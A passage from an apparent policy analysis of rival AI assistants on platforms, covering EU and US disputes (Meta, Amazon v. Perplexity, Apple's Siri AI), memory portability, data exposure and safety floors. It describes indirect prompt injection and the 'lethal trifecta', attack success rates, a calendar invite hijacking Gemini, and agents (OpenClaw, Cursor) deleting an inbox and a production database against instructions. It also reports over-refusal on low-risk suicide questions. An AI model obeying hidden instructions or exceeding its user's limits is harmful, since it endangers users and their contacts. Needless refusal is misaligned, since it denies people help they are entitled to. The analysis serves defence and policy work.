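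Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* explains that the measures the Italian authority was considering in November went beyond access and would also have stopped Meta from changing WhatsApp to "amplify the presence of Meta AI" at its competitors' expense. The EU order does not restrict the app's design in this way. Meta AI is part of WhatsApp's own interface, whereas a rival is one contact among many, and users have to know about it and find it.

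Meta said on the day of the order that it would appeal. It could argue before the EU's General Court that the matter was not urgent or that the harm was reversible. The Commission has lost such an argument before. In 2001 it imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a health data company, and the court suspended them within a few months because it doubted both the Commission's legal reasoning and its claim of irreparable harm. Unless the court suspends this order too, Meta must comply during an appeal or risk a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual turnover.

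### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

An outside agent needs no business interface, because it uses the same website and account as its user. The platform's owner can therefore try to stop it only with technical blocks and lawsuits. Amazon has used both against the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser.

Their dispute began with an earlier product. Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, wrote that in November 2024 Perplexity was buying goods for its users through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent shopping through customers' own accounts while presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon blocked the agent, but according to Kaba, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got around the block. Amazon sued that November.

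Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to stay away from stores that don't want them. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. Kaba also argued that Comet might miss the best price or delivery method, did not offer to add an item to an existing delivery, and put customers' data at risk.

Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). An agent that looks for one product at the lowest price has little use for sponsored listings. On appeal, Perplexity argued that its agent acts no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

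Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whom Perplexity's Comet agent works for. Amazon sees it as similar to a delivery company, which a restaurant may refuse to deal with. Perplexity sees it as similar to a friend sent to collect a customer's dinner, whom a restaurant would rarely turn away. Neither comparison fits well, because the customer chooses and instructs the agent, but Perplexity has its own commercial interests and receives pictures of the pages the agent visits.

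### What the courts have decided so far

On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent. She relied on Facebook's earlier victory over Power Ventures. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the ban before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August.

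The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the agent, Comet, runs on the user's own machine. When the user asks for a product, Comet takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, and that Perplexity does not access them.

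Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says the judges were concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an AI browser. The court also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September. The case is back in the lower court, and Comet's agent can keep shopping in the meantime.

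The victory is narrow. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges expressly declined to create a new legal regime for agents. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and Ropes & Gray expects that platforms could sue for breach of contract, trespass or unfair competition. The data company hiQ defeated LinkedIn under the same anti-hacking law, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

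If the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user may also be breaking its terms. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this question in comments on McCarthy's article. Amazon is unlikely to want to sue its own customers, but the threat of losing their accounts might make many of them stop using an agent.

The result also depended on how Perplexity built Comet. A court could reach the opposite conclusion about an agent that runs in a data centre and contacts Amazon from there. Such an agent can keep working after its user closes the laptop, so vendors may have to choose between a more useful design and a safer legal position.

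American law still gives users no right to bring an agent into an online store, and Amazon may continue to use technical means to block Comet. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) argues that people should have a legal right to use whatever tools they choose to reach their data and the services they depend on. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, a company that builds tools for AI agents, and so has an interest in the outcome. The proposed AI AGENT Act would give users a right of this kind.

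A right of access could also resolve the argument over disclosure. Ropes & Gray reports that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise its agent's traffic. Such a label would help Amazon trace fraud and faulty orders, but it would also make the agent easy to block. If stores could not block agents merely for being agents, vendors would lose their best reason for hiding them.

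### Whether people switch when someone asks them

A rival that overcomes refusals and fees still has to attract users, who usually start with the platform's own assistant. Research on search engines gives the best evidence of how much this default matters.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Hunt Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with American desktop users on why most of them stay with Google. They might find it a nuisance to change the setting, underestimate the alternatives, or never think about switching. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so the researchers tried several changes on different groups.

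When researchers required some Google users to choose between search engines, the share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points, which suggests that the nuisance of changing a setting explains little of why people stay with Google. The researchers offered other users money to use Bing for two weeks. Those who accepted thought better of Bing afterwards, on average, and 33 percent of them preferred to keep using it. When the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, many people did not change it back, though they could.

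The three results are consistent. People who have only used Google will choose it when asked, so a choice screen mostly reflects existing habits. Some change their minds after using the alternative, and those with no strong view stay with a new default just as they stayed with the old one.

Using a model based on the experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimated that correcting people's beliefs and removing the obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points but benefit users by only about $6 per person a year. For many people, then, the two search engines are close substitutes. However, the users who tried Bing had agreed to do so for money, and people who refuse such an offer may be more attached to Google.

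Europe's experience with choice screens is similar. After the European Commission ruled against Google in 2018 over its conduct on Android, Google began showing a choice of search engines on new phones in March 2020. Rivals initially had to bid for a place and pay Google whenever a user picked them. Google made the places free in September 2021.

*Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, by Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo, compares this screen with similar measures elsewhere. Google's share fell by roughly one percentage point in the EEA and by more than ten in Russia. Russians already knew a strong local search engine, Yandex, and the Russian screen also reached people who already had their phones, while the EEA screen appeared only when people set up a new device.

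Small competitors can gain users even when the market leader loses few. In March 2024, Apple introduced a choice of browsers on iPhones in the EU to comply with the Digital Markets Act. The browser company Brave said its daily installations there rose from about 7,500 to 11,000 within days. The gain was large for Brave but tiny compared with the number of iPhones in Europe.

Users also have to see the choice screen. Microsoft left a browser choice screen out of a Windows update for 14 months, and about 15 million Europeans did not see it. The European Commission, which had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance, fined the company €561 million in 2013.

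### What carries over to assistants

Familiarity may affect the choice of assistant differently from the choice of search engine. Google was both the default search engine and the best-known one. On a phone, the default assistant is Gemini or Siri, but many people already know ChatGPT, so a choice screen might lead more of them to switch than it did in search. OpenAI would probably gain the most, and a small European vendor would have the same trouble as a small search engine. This shift would still weaken the platform owner's control, but it would do little for variety among vendors.

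Users could be more likely to stay with a default assistant than with a default search engine. They can reach another search engine from any browser, but a rival assistant cannot work fully until the platform opens its features to it. Users who try a rival before then may not return when it improves.

The Bing experiment suggests that a trial would do more than a single question on a new phone. A platform could let the user try another assistant for two weeks, with the same permissions, and then ask which one to keep. But the trial would be less fair than the one for search, because an assistant usually gets better as it learns about its user.

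### The cost of leaving a memory behind

After two years, an assistant may have stored its user's allergies, colleagues' names and preferred train seat, and the tone to take with a difficult client. A rival starts without this information, so it will have to ask for it, and it may seem less intelligent simply because it knows less about the user.

This disadvantage can last for months. Suppose a new assistant would eventually save its user two minutes a day compared with the old one, but for the first 60 days the user loses five minutes a day explaining things again. Recovering those 300 minutes takes another 150 days, so the user is worse off for seven months in total. If the user could move the old memory across and cut the learning period to 10 days, the loss would be 50 minutes and the user would recover it by day 35.

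The new assistant is equally good in both cases. The figures are invented, but they show why a two-week trial could end with the user rejecting a better product. They also show how the old vendor gains from making memory difficult to move, since its assistant can become somewhat worse or more biased before users have a reason to leave.

### Moving the memory to a rival

What people call an assistant's memory consists of several kinds of information, and some are much easier to move than others.

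| Information | How a user could move it | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Past conversations | Download them and give the file to the rival | The rival must find the few useful details in thousands of messages |
| Saved notes | Copy them as text | Old or mistaken notes move too |
| Conclusions about the user | Ask the old vendor to write them out | The vendor may leave some out or store them in a form that only its own system can use |
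| Permissions and regular tasks | Set them up again | A weekly order or reminder may stop without the user noticing |

ChatGPT already lets people download their conversations. Anthropic offers a simpler way to move to Claude, in which the user asks the old assistant to write out everything it remembers and then pastes the answer into Claude. This works without the old vendor's cooperation, but the user can't tell whether the answer is complete.

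EU law helps with part of the problem. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format, and to have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. European data protection authorities interpret this right as covering records of what a person did on a service, but not the conclusions the company drew from them. A user could take two years of restaurant bookings to a new vendor, but the old vendor could keep its conclusion that the user prefers quiet places.

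The Digital Markets Act goes further for gatekeepers, which must give users free, continuous and real-time access to the data users provide or generate by using the service. A person could then keep two assistants up to date while trying them side by side, which would make the trial much fairer. But the duty covers only the services for which the Commission has designated a gatekeeper, so a popular assistant from another company could fall outside it.

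A reliable transfer would need a format that all vendors could read. Each entry would have to record what the assistant stored, when, and whether the user said it or the assistant guessed it. Without that last detail, the new assistant might treat an old guess as a fact. The new vendor would also need to treat every entry as information and never as an instruction, because an attacker could have planted text in the old assistant's memory.

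Some memory entries would concern other people, such as a friend's illness or a colleague's divorce. Keller's question about the cousin's photographs applies here too, since the friend never agreed to share anything with the new vendor. A readable list would at least let the user remove such entries before the transfer. Moving a memory also copies it, and the original stays with the old vendor until somebody deletes it.

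## Where the user's data goes and how an assistant can be turned against its user

An assistant copies personal data every day, while people rarely change vendors. Each time it sends text to a model on a company's servers, the user loses control of that copy. If someone hid instructions in that text, the assistant may also send private data to a stranger.

### What leaves the phone

In the changed-flight example, suppose a rival assistant looks for the new time in twelve unread messages. If it has direct access and its model runs in the cloud, the vendor receives the user's request, all twelve messages with their senders' names, and the friend's phone number. The vendor may also receive data the task doesn't require. According to Apple, the Commission's April draft for Android would have given an assistant a screenshot and information about the open apps each time the user called it. If the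 user were driving, that screenshot would show a map with their location.

Some of this data is more sensitive than it looks. The airline's message probably contains a booking reference, and on many airlines' websites that reference and a surname are enough to open the booking. According to a 2015 study that Apple cites, a list of the apps on a phone can identify the phone's owner because few people have the same combination. The app names can also suggest an illness or a religion.

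Several companies may keep copies of a conversation. The vendor may store it in the user's history, in logs that its staff use to investigate faults, and in the assistant's memory. If the vendor rents its model from another company, that company also receives the text and may set its own period for keeping it. A user who deletes the conversation in the app may remove only the copy they can see.

Under brokered access, the rival requests the new departure time from the platform's broker. The broker searches the messages and could return only the airline's message, or only the time. The vendor would then learn when the user is flying but not what the other eleven senders wrote. The broker still has to process all twelve messages, either on the phone or on the platform's servers.

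| | Direct access, model in the cloud | Direct access, model on the phone | Brokered access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival's vendor receives | The request, all twelve messages and the friend's number | Nothing, unless the app uploads logs | The request, and the airline's message or just the time |
| What the platform's owner receives | Nothing that the task requires | Nothing that the task requires | Possibly the rival's request, and the messages if the broker uses the cloud |
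| Who could keep a copy | The vendor and its model supplier | Whoever receives the logs, if there are any | The vendor, and possibly the platform's owner |

The broker protects the most data when the request is narrow. If the user asked for a summary of all unread messages, the broker would have to either release all twelve or write the summary itself, in which case the user would be getting the platform's assistant under a rival's name.

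### What the friend has exposed

One of the twelve messages may be from the friend, saying that the children are at their grandmother's and the whole household will leave for the airport at five. Under direct access, the vendor now has the friend's number, the children's whereabouts and a time when the house will be empty. The friend has no account with the vendor, so they cannot find the conversation in any settings menu.

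EU data protection law exempts purely personal activities, so the user probably doesn't break it by asking an assistant to read the message. The vendor has no such exemption, and the friend could ask it to disclose or delete the data. But the friend would first have to know which assistant the user has, and the vendor would have to find the message in someone else's account. Companies that get a person's data from somebody else must normally tell that person, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

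Assistants can also record people nearby who aren't using them. Research that Apple cites found that ordinary speech, television and radio can trigger a smart speaker by mistake. In 2017 a Burger King commercial deliberately used Google's wake phrase to make viewers' Google Home speakers respond. A phone that listens for several wake words at once will probably be triggered by mistake more often.

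Apple argues that a user's consent cannot justify risks to other people. Someone who hijacked an assistant could impersonate its user and defraud the user's contacts, who never agreed to that risk. Apple compares relying on the user's consent to letting drivers decide whether their cars should have brakes. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to Siri AI, because those contacts never agreed to let Apple's model read their messages either.

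Even without the friend's consent, vendors can reduce what they collect. An assistant with direct access could run its search for airline messages on the phone and send only the matches to the cloud. It could also leave facts about other people out of its memory. With direct access, however, the user has to rely on the vendor to take these steps.

### What on-device and sealed processing protect

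Running the model on the phone is the simplest way to keep the twelve messages private. The vendor then receives no text that it could keep, lose in a data breach or be ordered to give to a court. But a model small enough for a phone is usually less capable than one in a data centre, so it may misread the airline's message more often. The app around the model can still upload logs, and the reply to the friend has to leave the phone anyway.

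Sealed cloud processing is meant to let users run requests on a large model without its operator being able to read them. Apple's version is Private Cloud Compute, which *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (Apple, 2026) describes as extending the iPhone's privacy and security into the cloud. In the design Apple published in 2024, the phone encrypts each request so that only certain servers can read it. Before sending the request, the phone checks that those servers run software Apple has made available for outside inspection. The servers delete the request after answering, and Apple's administrators have no tool for reading it.

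This protects a request only while Apple's servers are processing it. If Siri passes the request to ChatGPT, OpenAI receives it under OpenAI's own terms. Users also have to trust that Apple's chips correctly report which software they are running, and few people can test this.

Running a model on the phone or on a sealed server doesn't make it less likely to follow a malicious instruction, and any message it sends as a result leaves the protected area. Sealed processing can also make an attack harder to investigate, because the servers keep no record of what the model read.

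A platform's owner can offer sealed processing without controlling a broker. Google and Meta have built similar systems for their own AI services, and a rival with direct access could do the same. Building such a system would be expensive for a small vendor unless a cloud company rented out the necessary servers.

### Why an assistant obeys a stranger's message

A model receives its vendor's instructions, the user's request and the twelve messages as one long text. Vendors train models to treat the messages as information, not orders, but training only makes this likely. Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it by keeping commands separate from data. Language models have no equally reliable separation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Apple, warned in December 2025 that "there's a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated".

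An indirect prompt injection is most dangerous when an assistant has private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that can't send anything out might be tricked into reporting the wrong flight time, but it couldn't forward the user's inbox. One that could access only the airline's message would have little to leak. If an assistant read only messages from people the user trusts, a stranger would have to take over one of their accounts first.

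The flight request needs all three abilities, and so do most of the tasks that make an agent worth having. Removing one of them makes the assistant safer but less useful. The ability to send is hard to remove completely, because opening a web page or inviting someone to a calendar event can also send information out.

The user may not notice that the assistant has been hijacked, because it can still tell the friend the correct time and report that it has done so, while also forwarding the inbox.

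### How often attacks succeed

Two large public competitions have measured how often people can make agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents from several vendors, of which more than 60,000, or about 3 percent, succeeded. Participants could make nearly every agent break most of its rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

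*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) covers only indirect injection, in which attacks are hidden in material such as emails, documents and code. The researchers came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University. All 13 models they tested were vulnerable. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent of attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent.

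An attacker whose attempts rarely work can still succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent | 5 percent | 39 percent |
| 8.5 percent | 8.5 percent | 59 percent | More than 99.9 percent |

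Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists a message once will often resist a similar one. People in a competition can also see what works and improve on it, which is harder against a stranger's phone. A finished assistant may also have filters that the tested models lacked. But a criminal can send the same message to a million people and needs only a few of them to have a vulnerable assistant. The competitions tested models that are no longer the newest, so the results are a better guide to the differences between vendors than to today's level of risk.

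Those differences are a reason to let users choose. The most vulnerable model in the later competition failed 17 times as often as the most resistant one. If a platform's owner allows only a vulnerable model, users cannot switch to a safer one. But few people know these rates or would think to compare them.

Apple also cites a study in which 17 of 18 models (94.4 percent) were vulnerable to direct prompt injection. In a direct attack, the attacker types the instructions into the model, so the result is less relevant to an assistant that reads its user's email.

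### Whether the platform's own assistant is safer

The incidents that Apple lists give little support to any claim by a platform's owner that its own assistant deserves deeper access because it is harder to hijack. In January 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that could expose a user's personal data after a single click. In March, others showed that Google's Vertex AI, a service for building AI products, gave models such broad default permissions that a compromised one could reach all of a project's data. *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi et al., 2025) showed that text in a calendar invitation could make Gemini, Google's consumer assistant, operate devices in a user's home.

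Independent agents have failed badly too. In February 2026 the agent OpenClaw deleted the entire inbox of a director at Meta, although she had told it to wait for her confirmation. In April the coding agent Cursor deleted a company's production database and backups in nine seconds. Both agents exceeded their instructions without an attacker's involvement.

This evidence suggests that hijacking is a danger of agents in general. But it consists of individual cases, so it cannot show whether platforms' assistants fail less often. Apple's June statement gives no attack figures for Siri AI. Apple used Google's models to build Siri AI's, but Apple's further training and safeguards could have made them more or less resistant than Gemini.

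Dishonest apps are a separate danger, and here the platform's owner has a better case. A criminal could publish an "assistant" designed to read bank messages. Apple describes a banking trojan that targeted more than 1,000 banking apps in 2022 by placing fake screens over the real ones. It also describes SharkBot, a trojan that misused an Android accessibility feature to read security codes and start transfers. Google and Apple can also exploit their users' data, but they are unlikely to steal money from users' bank accounts.

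In its comments, Apple treats hijacked assistants and dishonest vendors as parts of one problem, but they need different remedies. Checking vendors before they get access would exclude many dishonest ones, but it would not stop a stranger's message from hijacking an honest vendor's assistant. Limits on what an assistant can do would reduce the damage in both cases. Gemini and Siri AI need the same limits because they can also be hijacked.

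### Why Apple considers consent inadequate

In its May comments, Apple accepted that consent works when people understand the consequences, as when they subscribe to a newsletter. But it argued that nobody can foresee what an app will do with continuous access to the microphone, the screen and other apps, and that a warning covering everything would be too long to read.

Apple supports this with *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu et al., 2025), a study of 205 people. No participant gave an AI agent appropriate permissions for every type of data, and 90 percent gave it too many. When an agent wrongly stated that it needed certain data, 78.2 percent agreed to share it.

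Apple also objected to how the April draft handled permission requests. Developers could ask for consent inside their own apps and describe their use of the data in their own words, so a dishonest developer could make a dangerous request sound harmless. The draft also told Google to avoid "unnecessary recurring prompts", but Google and the Commission could have disagreed for years about which prompts were necessary.

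These objections apply most strongly to permission that people give once, in advance. A user who allows an assistant to "send messages" cannot know what it will send next month. It is easy to judge a message like "My flight now lands at 18:40" when the assistant shows the user the text and the friend's name just before sending it. But people who confirm dozens of such messages a day will stop reading them, so an assistant should ask only when a mistake would be serious.

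The user's phone has to enforce the confirmation, because a model can lose or fail to follow an instruction to ask first. The OpenClaw agent lost the instruction to wait. If the operating system had held back the deletion until the agent's owner tapped a button, the lost instruction would have done no harm. Phones already work partly this way. They run each app in a sandbox, a sealed compartment that keeps a fault in one app from spreading to the others. An assistant that operates other apps has to reach across these compartments, and Apple argues that only the operating system can then enforce limits everywhere.

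This is the most convincing part of Apple's case, but it does not show that the platform's owner must handle every request. An operating system can give an assistant direct access to messages and still require confirmation before it deletes them. The Commission's final decision on Android also relies on more than the user's consent, since it lets Google require certification for some features.

### How the Trusted System Agent would work

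By June, Apple had named its proposed broker, an AI agent inside the operating system, the Trusted System Agent. Apple has described its functions only in general terms, but the flight request would probably go as follows:

1. The user calls the rival assistant, which works out what the user wants.
2. The rival asks the system agent, in ordinary language, for the new flight time.
3. The system agent searches the messages, leaves out anything especially sensitive and returns what it considers necessary.
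4. The rival asks it to send the time to the friend.
5. The system agent checks whether this matches the user's request, asks for confirmation if it thinks that appropriate, and sends the message.

The check in the fifth step could stop the stranger's instruction, because forwarding the inbox to an unknown number doesn't match the user's request to send one message to one friend. But the system agent needs access to what the user said to the rival to make that comparison. Apple's software would have to process people's conversations with Apple's competitors, though it might do so on the phone.

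The system agent could also be attacked. It has to understand requests in ordinary language and read the twelve messages, so a hidden instruction could reach its model. A successful attack would affect every assistant on the phone. However, Apple would have only one component to test and repair, and could limit it more strictly than a general-purpose assistant. A broker that followed fixed rules would be harder to hijack, but it might not be able to find the flight time.

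Apple says vendors would have less work because the system agent would turn their models' requests into reliable actions. But a vendor that was better at searching messages or operating apps would lose most of that advantage.

### The 18-month plan and the Commission's refusal

On 8 June 2026, the day it introduced Siri AI, Apple announced that it would leave the new assistant out of iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 in the EU. Apple said it had offered to launch Siri AI there while it phased in the Trusted System Agent over 18 months, and that the Commission had rejected this and every other proposal. Apple argued that the Commission's interpretation of the Digital Markets Act would force it to let any assistant control other apps and access private data directly as soon as Siri AI became available.

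The Commission gives a different account. Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met European privacy and security standards and had simply asked for an exemption. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), the spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, says an exemption would have denied every other AI agent an equal chance on the iPhone. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* adds that an exemption would have been illegal and might have strengthened Apple's position in a new market. It also says that the Act does not prohibit Siri AI, and that Apple must give others equivalent features "subject to user consent".

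Apple and the Commission may be describing the same offer, in which Siri AI would have started with full access and its rivals would have received theirs in stages. Apple calls this a gradual rollout, while the Commission considers it an exemption for as long as rivals have less access than Siri AI. They also disagree about whether Apple had a concrete proposal for what would follow. Neither statement includes enough technical detail to show whether the Trusted System Agent would eventually have met the legal duty.

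If Siri AI had reached European iPhones in September 2026, the 18 months would have ended in March 2028. Google must open most of its features to rivals by August 2027, about seven months earlier. Gemini can keep its advantage on Android until then, so Apple could fairly ask why it can't have a transition period too. The Commission could answer that Gemini was already on the market when the Commission began its case, and that Google's deadlines are binding. Apple had not yet launched Siri AI and could have prepared access for rivals first.

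### What has happened since June

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the dispute with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, in a video call on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, reported that the launch remained blocked.

The tone improved in the autumn, when Apple also began to call the cooperation constructive. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) relayed a podcaster's report that the situation was more hopeful than Apple's official wording suggested. The article also gave spring 2027 as the expected launch date, but that was a guess.

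On 8 December, Cook's successor, John Ternus, said in Berlin that Apple wanted to make Siri AI available to everyone while preserving privacy and security. According to trend.at's *KI-Siri* (2026), the EU version was still available only on Macs. Ternus's remarks suggest that Apple still wants an agreement, but they do not show whether the Trusted System Agent would be part of it.

### Why Siri AI is available on European Macs

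*Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that the Act's gatekeeper duties do not cover macOS, because the Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS but not the Mac's operating system. Apple can therefore offer Siri AI on a Mac without giving rivals equal access.

A Mac is more open than an iPhone. With the user's permission, Mac apps can read files, record the screen and control other programs. A European can therefore run Siri AI on a Mac alongside a rival agent with much of the access Apple considers too dangerous on a phone. This weakens the claim that Siri AI and deeply integrated rivals cannot safely share a device. It also supports the Commission's view that Apple could launch Siri AI on iPhones but has chosen not to accept the conditions.

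Apple can reply that phones are different because they travel with their owners, constantly track their location, and often receive the codes that protect bank accounts. Apple also designed the iPhone to separate apps more strictly, and its customers may have chosen it for that reason. Agents can do damage on Macs too, as the Meta director whose inbox OpenClaw deleted had to run to a Mac mini to stop it. But Apple accepts that risk on its own computers and lets their owners decide.

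### What a broker could see and slow down

Bruegel (2026) notes that operating systems can already limit what rival AI services do. A broker would extend that control to individual requests. If the broker reported those requests to Apple, the company could learn which tasks people give to ChatGPT or Claude, which tasks fail and which are becoming popular, and use this to improve Siri AI. Apple could prevent this by keeping the records on the phone, but outsiders would need a way to confirm that it did.

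The broker could also slow rivals down without refusing any requests. If it added half a second to each request, a rival would finish the flight task, which needs six requests, three seconds later than an assistant that bypassed the broker. Extra confirmations would also slow rivals down. If the phone showed "Are you sure?" whenever a rival sent a message but never when Siri did, users might conclude that the rival was less safe.

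Apple could disadvantage rivals without intending to. Its engineers would naturally design the broker for the tasks they know from Siri AI, so a rival with a new kind of task would have to wait until Apple supported it. In May, Apple promised rivals equivalent ways to be invoked and equivalent places on the screen, but not equivalent data and actions. Its June statement went further and offered access to the same features and capabilities as Siri AI.

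Apple would have a strong reason to fix the broker's delays and mistakes if Siri AI had to use it too. If Apple considers the broker necessary because agents are easy to hijack, it has no security reason to exempt its own agent.

### Direct and brokered access compared

| | Direct access | Brokered access |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The vendor may receive far more than the task needs | The vendor can receive less, but the platform may learn about the user's requests to rivals |
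| Security | A hijacked or dishonest assistant can misuse everything the user has allowed | The broker can block suspicious actions, but one flaw could affect every assistant |
| Equal function | Rivals can work much as the platform's assistant does and can invent new uses | Rivals depend on what the broker understands and how fast it works |
| Ease of checking | Developers can test the platform's interfaces but cannot see what each vendor does with the data | Experts can examine one component, but unfair treatment is hard to prove |

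A broker protects privacy better than direct access for narrow requests if it runs on the phone and reports nothing to the platform's owner. If it runs on ordinary servers, the user has only changed which company reads the inbox. Direct access protects data about as well when the rival's model runs on the phone and the app uploads nothing, but the user has to trust each new vendor to keep the data there.

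A broker can compare an action with the user's request and block it if the two don't match, which a list of permissions cannot do. No published test shows how often Apple's broker would catch an attack or block a legitimate request. An operating system that gives the assistant direct access could also apply some fixed limits, such as a ban on reading passwords or a confirmation before the first payment to a new recipient.

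A broker's main weakness is in providing equal function, and whether it does so would also be hard to check. If the broker is a language model, it may answer the same request differently on different days. A rival that received the wrong message could not easily tell whether the cause was bias, a bug or chance. Direct access has the opposite problem. A regulator can confirm that the phone provides the same data to everyone, but would have to investigate dozens of vendors to learn what they do with it.

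The two designs can be combined. A phone could let assistants read and search directly, with the user's permission, and send only risky actions through a checkpoint that also applied to the platform's own assistant. In the flight example, the rival assistant would find the new time itself. The checkpoint would allow a short message to the friend, whom the user had named. If the assistant tried to forward the inbox to an unknown number, the checkpoint would hold the message until the user had seen the recipient and the contents. The vendor might still receive all twelve messages, and the checkpoint would not detect an error if the assistant had read the wrong time.

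## How a minimum standard of safety can be kept across many models

A checkpoint on the phone could stop an assistant from forwarding someone's inbox, but it has no effect on what the assistant tells its user. A model can explain how to make a nerve agent, or encourage a depressed teenager toward suicide, without opening an app or sending a message. If a platform offers twenty models, somebody has to decide what all twenty must refuse or prevent, and then check whether they do.

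### What a safety floor might cover

People agree about the worst failures more than they agree about the cases close to them. The table gives examples of both.

| Subject | What nearly everyone would require | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | No encouragement and no instructions | How frankly to discuss suicide, and when to alert somebody |
| Minors | No sexual conversations with children | At what age the stricter rules end, and whether adults must prove their age |
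| Illegal images | No sexual images of children and no fake nudes of real people | Adult erotica and mocking pictures of politicians |
| Dangerous instructions | No working recipe for a chemical or biological weapon | Drug doses, lock-picking and methods of testing computer security |
| Unauthorised actions | No payments or messages that the user did not ask for | How often the assistant should ask for confirmation |

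The law already settles part of the middle column. In its May comments, Apple pointed out that EU institutions wanted to ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), so a platform that keeps such tools out is enforcing the law rather than its own preferences.

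For the items in the right-hand column, a minimum standard can easily end up imposing the platform's opinions. Assisted dying is legal in the Netherlands, so a rule against any practical conversation about ending one's life would stop a Dutch patient from asking how the procedure works. Some charities publish drug doses because people who take drugs anyway are less likely to die if they know the doses. The minimum standard should not restrict swearing, adult fiction or political opinions. Platforms offer several models so that an adult who dislikes how one handles these subjects can pick another.

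Protecting minors is also difficult in practice because a user's age is not visible to the model. If every vendor had to check ages itself, each might collect passports or face scans. The platform often has the user's age already, since many parents set up a child's account on the phone. It could give vendors an age range without a name. Small vendors could then apply stricter rules to children without building their own age checks.

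### How much models differ

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets around a model's training. The American models complied with 8 percent. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely to follow hidden instructions that diverted them from their task.

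The center belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, so it has an interest in the result. But the gap is large, and the public competition on indirect prompt injection also found a wide gap. The figures show how much models available at the same time can differ in safety. Vendors have since replaced these models, so the figures are weak evidence of which vendor is safest today.

Models are harder to rank on self-harm. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had first rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the most dangerous questions, always directly answered the safest, and were inconsistent on those in between. Gemini was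 much less likely to answer directly, even when a question carried little risk.

Whether Gemini was the safest of the three depends on what counts as a failure. Gemini looks good for its caution if only harmful answers count, but worse if refusing to give a worried parent basic statistics counts too. A minimum standard that penalised only harmful answers would push every vendor towards refusing more.

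A single safety score would also hide how a model's safety differs between areas. In the experiments on advertising, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended sponsored flights less often than its main competitors, but in another test it nearly always failed to disclose the sponsorship. A minimum standard therefore needs a separate requirement for each kind of failure, so that strong resistance to hackers cannot offset dangerous medical advice.

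### How a few users can change the total

Suppose a failure is any answer or action that breaks the floor. The overall failure rate H on a platform is the sum of each model's share of use, s, multiplied by its own failure rate, f:

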